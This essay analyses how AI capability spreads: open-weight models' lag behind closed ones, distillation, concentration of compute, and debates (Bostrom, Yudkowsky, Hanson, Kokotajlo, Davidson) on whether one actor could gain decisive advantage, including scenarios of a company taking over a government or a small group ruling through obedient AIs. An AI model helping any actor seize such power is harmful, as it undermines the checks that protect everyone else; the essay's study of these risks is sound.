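Companies released several large open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to the investor Tunguz. GLM-5.3 followed in August. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on 1 December.

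To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been better by more than chance could explain. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one.

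Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first public closed model to score at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, about half the lag of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

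Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have made their own comparisons. AISI looked only at cybersecurity, meaning how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers only cybersecurity.

| Source | Open models and ability compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
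| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for earlier open models |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
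| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Ergo, general ability, at release | 175 days |

These numbers show no clear trend since 2025. Epoch's average has lengthened slightly, AISI's has shortened, and the newest Chinese model came out closer to the leader than DeepSeek-R1 did. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1.

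That analysis also found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, so their models may do better on it than on new work. Amazon's figures fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On private programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 78.7. On Amazon's longest tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Amazon's choice of tasks may favour Ergo, but even Ergo scored only 20.5 on the longest ones.

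A follower can be about three months behind on a general index and much further behind on long, unfamiliar jobs. For many purposes that may be close enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

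### What the weights are good for

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on her own computers, so she doesn't have to send her data to anyone else. She can train it further on her own examples and remove restrictions its maker built in. The maker can't switch it off, raise its price or replace it with a version she likes less. A customer of a hosted model has none of this control, except that some providers will train a version on the customer's data and keep that version on their own machines.

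She can also read every number in the file, but she learns less from this than a mechanic learns from opening an engine. Nobody can fully explain what the numbers do, including the people who trained the model. Open weights therefore let people change a model and keep using it without understanding much about it, which is almost the reverse of a tractor with locked software.

Running a large model is expensive. The smallest version of Ergo is a 626-gigabyte download, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes eight of them, and more in practice. A hospital group could buy such a machine, but most households have to wait for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less.

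Most people who use large open models probably rent them from hosting companies. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume that OpenAI sold to software developers in late March. Fireworks' customers don't hold the weights, but if it raises its prices or closes their accounts, they can look for another company that runs the same model. Open weights can therefore reduce dependence even for people who never download them.

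Licences can weaken this effect. According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, anyone may run, alter and build on Ergo for free, but a company whose group has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell hosted access to it. Amazon sells hosted access itself, so its larger competitors in that business need its agreement to offer Ergo. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

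Having a model's weights also isn't enough to build the next model. That takes data, people and a lot of computing power, though a follower may need much less than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that in about five weeks. Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier, has about the same score on Epoch's index and took an estimated 86 times as much computing. The Grok figure is speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments that come before the final training run. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that followers can use much less computing power than leaders.

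### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can save money by learning from the leader's model. In a method called distillation, it sends that model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model to give similar ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original Meta model.

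Hosted AI models are an awkward case for Buterin's premise about sealed products. European potters could learn almost nothing about the kiln from a porcelain cup. A hosted model is also closed in the sense he means, but a follower can train its own model on the answers, and correct, fully worked solutions to hard problems are especially useful for this. The process resembles what Compaq did when it reproduced the behaviour of IBM's program without copying the code.

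To use distillation, a follower needs a good base model and enough computers to train it, and it can learn only what its questions draw out of the stronger model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style more easily than its accuracy. Because distillation copies a model that already exists, a follower that relies on it can shorten its lag but cannot easily take the lead.

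Providers have responded with contracts, secrecy and policing. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. OpenAI shows only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o1, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. But DeepSeek published its own model R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its answers.

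A U.S. House committee on competition with China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models, and called for stricter export controls. Controls on chips limit how much a developer can do with a model's answers, though they don't stop anyone from collecting them.

The providers' defences also affect honest customers. Customers who want to check how a model reached its conclusion now see less of its reasoning, because a competitor might copy it. In this case, the leak of ideas to competitors gave providers a reason to make their products more closed, a connection missing from Buterin's argument.

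### Who owns the computers

Computing power is the most concentrated of the four. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google leads, with about a quarter of all that suppliers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Computing power is also concentrated in one country. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives the American share as 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls. *What Huawei's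 Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

This makes the short lag of Chinese open models more surprising. If progress depended only on computing power, a country with a tenth as much should be far more than a few months behind. Published methods, skilled engineers and distillation must be making up for much of the difference.

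The companies that train the best models often rent their computers from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the computers they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer can therefore rent computers without needing permission from a leading laboratory.

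But the newcomer would need a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Renting again raises the question of who decides matters that a contract doesn't cover. Anthropic fully controls its own weights but runs them largely on machines owned by Amazon and Google, which both make competing models. If demand suddenly doubled, or a government ordered the owners to stop serving a customer, Anthropic would depend on its contracts and on how quickly it could move to other machines. Google comes closest to controlling every layer because it has its own laboratory and data centres and designs its own chips. But it needs other companies to make them, and factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

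### Withheld ideas and published weights

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish how or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also tightened security around their most capable models.

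This is the opposite of "ideas up", because people outside the two companies and the government know only that the weaknesses exist and that they don't affect the newer American standards. Even that much helps anyone looking for the weaknesses, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped its competitors. The companies accept that others could make similar discoveries, and say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Some other work is public, since Anthropic had already published papers on a different kind of cryptography. The case therefore supports the narrower point that leading laboratories now hold back some ideas because the ideas are dangerous, regardless of their commercial value.

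The measured lag also understates the real gap because it compares open models only with closed models that the public can use. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. An open model that matches it 64 days after the release is then about five months behind the laboratory. If laboratories waited six months before release, the real gap would grow to about eight months while the published figure stayed the same.

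Open weights fit Buterin's pattern just as badly, for the opposite reason. Anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2, retrain it and sell the result, far more than most commercial software allows. This layer of AI is therefore not a purely hosted product controlled by two or three companies, though someone in 2022 could have been sure it would be.

But publication depends on a few companies. Although they can't take back weights that are already on thousands of disks, they can decide not to publish the next set. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, in 2024. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Meta has since published an open version, which scored 28.1 on Amazon's private programming tasks, less than half of Ergo's 65.4. Alibaba likewise publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others, including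 Qwen3-Max, on its own computers.

It is therefore too simple to say that, in AI, ideas now spread more and control spreads less. Far more people can use AI, but using it does not give them control over it. Control of trained models has also spread, though the widely held models are a few months behind the leading ones, while control of the computers AI runs on has become more concentrated. Ideas still spread fast enough to keep Chinese developers close to the leading laboratories, even though those laboratories withhold some of their findings.

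How much this matters to a follower depends on what it wants to do. A health service that needs a model to sort letters and draft records can download one of today's open models and use it for ten years, whatever the model's maker or any foreign government decides. But a country that wants to train the best model of 2028 needs a supplier willing to sell it the chips.

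## Whether weak diffusion would let one actor dominate

A supplier can keep a country behind for years by refusing to sell it chips, but the leading country may still be unable to dominate it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to let one actor achieve "complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage and choose not to use it. The United States may have had one from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not try to take over the world.

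Weak diffusion alone would not let one actor dominate. The leader would also have to become stronger than everyone else combined, and then impose its will on countries that can fight back.

### Why no country has run away with the lead

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, raised Buterin's puzzle. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep pulling further ahead, yet none has. He answered that knowledge soon crosses borders. China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3 because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out.

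Where improvements don't spread between groups, he argued, leads do keep growing. The ancestors of humans left chimpanzees increasingly far behind because the genes that improved human brains never reached chimpanzees. A milder example is Europe and the Americas, which had almost no contact before 1492. When they met, only the Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships.

Yudkowsky thought each project's AI might be so different that an improvement to one would be useless to the others, and that the leading projects might publish little. A project seven days ahead could then improve its AI so quickly that its rivals never caught up. He also described the opposite extreme, in which AIs are similar and their owners sell one another improvements because an invention earns more when many people buy it than when only its owner uses it. He leaned towards the first, mainly because he expected AIs to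 gain a great deal from improving themselves. So far the industry looks more like the second, since followers have learned enough from the leaders' methods and their AIs' answers to stay within months of them.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, part of a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, that research on innovation and economic growth was a good guide to AI. In *Dreams of Autarky*, an older essay he brought into the debate, he accused futurists of forgetting how much every group depends on all the others. A team that cuts itself off has only its own discoveries to work with. He wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that small connected groups are still far more capable. He has compared a lone project that takes over the world to a medieval blacksmith who invents industry in his forge.

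Hanson also warned that the fear of domination could bring it about. If powerful groups believe that the winner of a technological race will take everything, they stop sharing, and then the winner may really take everything. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology:

- If progress is smooth, nobody dominates even if nobody shares.
- If it is fairly steep, one participant pulls ahead when everyone hoards discoveries, but not when they share.
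- If there are cliffs, one discovery can let its owner take over, however much everyone shared before.

Diffusion decides the outcome only when progress is fairly steep. Buterin's main argument therefore assumes fairly steep progress, although the sudden leap he described to 80,000 Hours would be steeper than that. Yudkowsky thought AI development involved such leaps. Hanson replied that people's expectation of a single winner is not enough reason to consider a technology unusually likely to produce one.

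### How long a lead has to be

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that one actor could dominate even without a cliff. He restated and corrected his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, and a "soft takeoff" means that AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He started from military history. Since industrialisation, he thought, a 30-year lead over everyone else would probably have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Leads that long are fairly common today, and a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can.

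Kokotajlo then realized that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world produces 100 important ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old speed. Faster progress therefore shortens the leader's actual lead in time as well as the lead it would need to gain control.

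If the leader gets nine tenths of its new ideas from public sources, faster progress speeds up its followers too. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the most important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. He expected it to take over the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand dealing, rather than by fighting the American army. That danger depends little on whether rivals can copy the company's products.

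### Outgrowing everyone else

Bostrom's definition suggests conquest, but a country might also become dominant by growing. Forethought's analysis of this possibility, which Tom Davidson wrote in August 2025, is openly speculative. It can be set out as five premises:

1. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, the growth rate itself keeps rising.
2. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones, so leads widen.
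3. A country or bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow the others even if they all trade with one another.
4. The leader in AI, or a bloc around it, could reach that share.
5. It could also keep the others from copying its technology.

An example in the analysis shows how much a modest lead could grow. Suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, the smaller one needs 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger one stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller.

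Because of trade, the threshold is half of world output, and the United States produces only about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. He cites Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce over 70 per cent of the total. The same growth would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, its share never came near half, and other countries later caught up.

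An alliance would start closer to dominance than a single country would. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of world output. Without Australia, their share would fall below half.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other places. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60 per cent of the world economy would still have that share, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

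This works only if every country loses the same proportion of its output. If the leader's output falls to a third of its earlier level while the other countries, which still trade with one another, keep two thirds of theirs, the leader's share drops from 60 to 43 per cent and the others can outgrow it.

Another objection is that members of a winning bloc might be the next to lose. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody form a bloc at all. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, and that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away. The second reply seems stronger, since China and the Soviet Union fought over their border in 1969 even though both were communist.

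Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. To prevent it, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling many things that foreigners could learn from. Each sale makes the buyer and the seller richer. It also teaches the buyer's country something, which weakens the leader's position, but the seller has no reason to take that into account. A government that banned such sales would make its own citizens poorer and exclude friendly democracies from the trade. Davidson can imagine two kinds of actor trying anyway: a small group that has seized power and runs the state with obedient AIs, or an American-led alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries. Existing export controls on chips are a step toward the second, and a Chinese-led bloc could restrict sales in the same way.

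Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion, and he does not know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks ordinary business keeps diffusion strong unless a government interferes, whereas Buterin worries that companies weaken diffusion in the ordinary course of business by selling sealed products.

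Davidson suggests that a leader could stay ahead even after technology reached its limits by claiming resources that nobody owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that advantage even after everyone else had learned its methods. The followers would have the ideas and full control of the technology, but not enough energy to use it on the same scale.

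### American AI in German factories

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI companies could earn enormous sums by working with foreign businesses. For example, their systems might show workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

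But having the robots in Germany would not necessarily give anyone there control over them. Davidson asks whether American companies could tell their AIs not to help foreign firms copy the technology. If they did, the factory's owner would be like the chemical company that owned its whole plant but could not make the catalyst.

One way to measure the owner's control is to ask what would happen if the American company withdrew its AI. If German engineers could repair and redesign the robots with another model, Germany would have caught up, even though it had started by renting. If the robots kept working but nobody could improve them, the factory would slowly fall behind. If they stopped at once, the owner would have robots it couldn't use. All three factories would look the same in statistics on where the world's robots are.

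The German government would still have some power because it could tax whatever the factories produced, as Davidson pointed out in a discussion with Kokotajlo after the analysis appeared. If several AI companies competed for German customers, German firms might also keep most of the profits and use them to buy better technology. Money would be less useful if only one company had the best AI and cared more about keeping its lead than about the income.

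Kokotajlo expects such a company to keep its best systems, sell the second best, and refuse any sale that might create a rival. He compared the German factories to the mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and India, a comparison Davidson called "chilling". Those mines and railways also stood on local soil, and some resulted from peaceful trade.

Davidson's argument for diffusion therefore supports the spread of use much better than the spread of control. It still gives some support for the spread of control, because people can take robots apart and a follower can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. How much this spreads control depends on how quickly they can do it.

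### Copying at a hundred times normal speed

Kokotajlo's main reply to Davidson was that people copy at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He expected many designs to be too hard for humans to understand, and others to be too hard to manufacture. Spying would also get harder, because once AIs did the research, few people would be left to bribe.

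Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so he saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers whose AI was as good as the leader's, but he did not expect them to have AI that good in time.

The table shows how much this matters if people without AI need two years to copy a product and the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed.

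| How much AI speeds up the follower's copying | Time needed to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in normal years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 2 years | 200 years |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 20 years |
| 100 times | 1 week | 2 years |

A follower whose AI is as good as the leader's is no further behind than before the acceleration, but it falls 20 years behind if its AI is only very good. The follower might therefore need to control an AI close to the best, since the leader could prevent an AI it hosts from helping with copying.

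Davidson conceded that a six-month lag in AI at the height of such an acceleration might leave German firms too slow to catch up. But he expects progress in AI software to run into limits eventually. Followers would then get roughly equal AI, and they would have time to recover if robots and factories still took years to multiply. Kokotajlo expects the growth in factories to overlap with the growth in AI, so the leader would already be out of reach by the time followers had equal AI. He also thinks the leader would use its months-long lead to slow its rivals through political manoeuvres or weapons.

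They also disagreed about ASML. Davidson thought it could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and do business with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson doubted this would be quick, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

Nobody has seen technology advance nearly this fast, so both men are extrapolating. The Soviet atomic bomb is one of the better-documented cases of copying under pressure. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying most likely sped it up, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. It also argues that spying will probably matter less for AI if progress comes mainly from building bigger models, which need data centres that a spy cannot steal along with the method.

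### Whether a company could do it

Davidson also considers whether a single company could dominate. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's chips. He reckons this would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, but production also takes machines, buildings and vehicles. The world has about $400 trillion worth of these, far more than any company could buy.

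The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up with its AI. If the machines doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion worth, more than the rest of the world has. If they doubled once a year, as he estimated for the period just after human-level AI, it would end with about $1.7 trillion worth, less than 0.5% of the world's stock. The initial $1 trillion alone equals 25 years of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

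Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company's managers can refuse sales that would help competitors, whereas a government has to control thousands of firms. But a company is subject to a government's laws, and it would have to persuade that government to do nothing while it built an industrial base large enough to equip an army. Davidson considered this plausible but unlikely. He later decided that his calculation should start from a point when the company's AI would be much better. That made him take the possibility more seriously, but he still thinks it probably wouldn't happen.

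### Nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, objected that even an overwhelming economic lead would not let one country dominate others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large population and an advanced economy to defend itself. Now it only needs to be able to strike back after an attack, so a country with a small economy can deter one with a very large economy on any matter it considers important enough.

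Davidson accepted that leaving this out had been an oversight, but he did not think it settled the matter. The main counterargument is that an economic lead this large would also bring a lead in weapons. The leader might learn to find every submarine and shoot down every missile, or move so much of its industry into space that a nuclear attack could not ruin it.

A defence of this kind would have to be almost perfect, because even if it stopped 95 per cent of 50 warheads, two or three would get through. The leader could not test it under real conditions beforehand, and a threatened country might act before the defence was ready. Deterrence is therefore a strong objection to Bostrom's "complete" domination in the near future, but a weaker one if the leader can safely wait decades for its technology to improve.

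But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The leader could dominate many of the others, except those that a nuclear power was willing to protect. Nuclear weapons can also protect a country from conquest and still leave it as dependent on its suppliers as any other country. If a foreign company raised its prices or cut off a government's office software, the government would be very unlikely to respond with a nuclear attack.

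### One ruler, a few rivals or a bloc

Weak diffusion could therefore concentrate power in several ways short of one actor ruling the world. The table lists what each would require.

| Outcome | What it needs besides weak diffusion | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few rivals share control | The leaders stay close to one another, and outsiders cannot buy or build their way in | A leader gives outsiders control to win customers or allies, or the leaders go to war |
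| One bloc dominates | Its members have more than half of world output and share technology only among themselves | Members sell to outsiders or leave, or outsiders have nuclear weapons |
| One actor dominates | It becomes stronger than all the others combined and finds a way round nuclear deterrence | It splits, its own people resist, or its rivals attack before it is ready |

The outcome that requires the fewest extra assumptions is that a few rivals share control. Leaders can do much to keep up with one another through ideas alone, because each has the engineers and computers to act on them. Outsiders without these need far more than ideas. If ideas spread easily and control does not, the likely result is a small group of leaders that keep pace with one another while everyone else depends on them. The disadvantages of size matter less in this case, since no member of the group has to govern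 the world.

The rivals could still fight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance. That could preserve the group of rivals, as long as the sabotage does not lead to war.

Rivals might also agree to watch one another. In *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels forced to race, according to a Lawfare interview with Kokotajlo. But if they shared what they learned only with each other, they could stay level while other countries fell further behind.

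A bloc needs strong diffusion among its members and weak diffusion to outsiders. Each new member adds output, but also companies that want to sell to outsiders and people who might leak secrets. Growth therefore causes disputes between governments over who may sell what to whom. One member could also come to control the bloc without anyone leaving. If American companies ran the AI in German, Japanese and Australian factories and could switch it off, the alliance would have most of the world's output, but the United States would control much of it.

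Diseconomies of scale would matter most for a single actor. A government that dominated the world would have to supervise officials everywhere, and some of them would have ambitions of their own. Obedient AIs might replace the officials, so domination by one actor relies heavily on Buterin's premise that automation weakens diseconomies of scale. Other countries would also have time to see the threat coming, unless the leader grew extremely fast. A country that expects to be helpless in two years has a stronger reason to fight now than later, which makes the period before the leader has secured its advantage especially dangerous.

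## Policies meant to spread control

To counter a widening lead, Buterin proposes making leaders share more of what they have. In *Balance of power*, he lists measures that he thinks already do this and suggests some that nobody has tried, and these measures differ considerably in what they spread.

| Measure | What it mainly spreads | What a follower may still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sci-Hub | Ideas | Skill, equipment and permission |
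| Bans on non-compete agreements | Skill | Equipment, money and patents |
| Forced technology transfer | Skill, sometimes designs | The leader's newest technology |
| Copyleft licences | The ability to change and run software | Hardware that accepts the changed software |
| Common standards such as USB-C | The ability to connect to a product | The ability to change that product |
| Adversarial interoperability | The ability to connect to a product, or change it, without permission | Legal protection |
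| Border charge on proprietary products | Whatever the charge rewards makers for opening | Anything a maker would rather pay to keep closed |
| Harberger tax on patents | Permission | Know-how that the patent leaves out |

Sci-Hub is a website that gives away millions of research papers, mostly without the publishers' permission. It lets a physicist in Lagos read the same papers as one in Boston, which may help her country build absorptive capacity. But access to papers on chip-making doesn't give a country the factories to make chips. If Buterin is right that ideas already spread quickly, Sci-Hub gives followers more ideas, which are what they already have most of.

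### Letting people take their skills elsewhere

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Employees take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, so banning these agreements spreads skill. The United States has no national ban, although Buterin cites a U.S. ban as an example.

In May 2024 the FTC published a rule that would have stopped employers from making new non-competes from 4 September. On 20 August a federal court in Texas set the rule aside, finding that the FTC had exceeded its authority. According to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), the commission voted 3 to 1 on 5 September 2025 to drop its appeals and removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026. The vote took place almost four months before Buterin published his essay.

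Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that non-competes can be "pernicious" but called the rule plainly illegal. The FTC now challenges them one company at a time. The day before his statement, it stopped a pet cremation business, Gateway Pet Memorial Services, from using most non-competes. The FTC had estimated that 30 million Americans were bound by a non-compete, so this approach could take a long time.

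Some states have gone further. In March 2026 Washington passed a law that voids nearly all non-competes from 30 June 2027. WorldatWork, an association for pay specialists, counts Washington as the seventh state with a comprehensive ban. But the law firm Faegre Drinker names only four earlier bans in *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) and treats other states' restrictions as narrower.

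Two bills in Congress would limit non-competes, though neither has become law. One would ban them for people who earn less than $100,000 a year, McGreevy (2026) reports in *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*. That might help a hairdresser find a better job, but it wouldn't cover most of the engineers whose knowledge a rival wants. The other bill is broader and would cover employees in general, with some exceptions, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026).

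Most of the evidence on pay also concerns workers unlike those engineers. Oregon stopped enforcing non-competes for hourly workers in 2008, and EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) reports an estimate that this raised their average hourly pay by 2 to 3 per cent.

Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied inventors instead. In 1985 Michigan's legislature repealed an old law and, apparently by accident, made non-competes enforceable. Michigan's inventors then became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialities. An accidental change is unlikely to have been a response to something already happening to inventors' careers.

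Non-competes may have benefits too. Jessica Jeffers found that when states made them easier to enforce, established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, while fewer new firms entered. An employer has more reason to pay for training or equipment if its staff can't take what they learn to a rival. So a ban spreads skill and helps new firms, but established firms invest less.

China used a more direct method. From 1994 it required any foreign company that wanted to build cars there to have a Chinese partner with at least half of the joint venture. Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li used detailed ratings of car quality to test whether the Chinese partners learned from the foreign companies. If a foreign company's cars had especially good engines, for example, its partner's own cars should have improved more in engines than in other respects. The partners'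 cars did follow this pattern, compared with the cars of Chinese companies that had no tie to that foreign company.

But most of the improvement did not require the joint ventures. Much of the knowledge spread through parts suppliers and workers who changed jobs, and both could have reached Chinese companies without a shared owner. China ended the ownership limit for passenger cars in 2022, and its foreign investment law has forbidden officials to force technology transfers since 2020. American and European companies have complained for years that officials applied pressure informally.

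### Licences and standards

Copyleft relies only on copyright and needs no government programme. Under the best-known copyleft licence, the GPL, anyone who distributes a changed version of a program must provide its source code.

In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular home router, the Linksys WRT54G, ran on Linux, which has this licence. After they complained, Linksys published the router's code. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that people can still install on hundreds of kinds of router. This spread control in the full sense, since owners could change the software and keep using the hardware after the maker stopped supporting it.

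TiVo, which made video recorders, also used Linux and published its changes. But its recorders ran only versions with TiVo's cryptographic signature. Owners had the source code and permission to change it, but couldn't run their modified versions on the recorders. In 2007, a new version of the GPL prohibited this restriction in consumer products, but Linux's developers kept the old version.

The ordinary GPL also lets a company keep its changes to a program private if it runs the program only on its own computers, because it isn't distributing the program. A stricter licence, the AGPL, requires the company to offer the modified source code to people who use the program over a network, so many companies avoid AGPL software. Copyleft can therefore keep shared code open, but it doesn't constrain a leader rich enough to write all its own software.

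Common standards do less for each user than other policies meant to spread control, but they reach more users. European Union law has required new phones to charge by USB-C since December 2024, and new laptops since April 2026. Anyone can now make an iPhone charger without licensing Apple's old connector, but this doesn't give anyone control over the iPhone's software.

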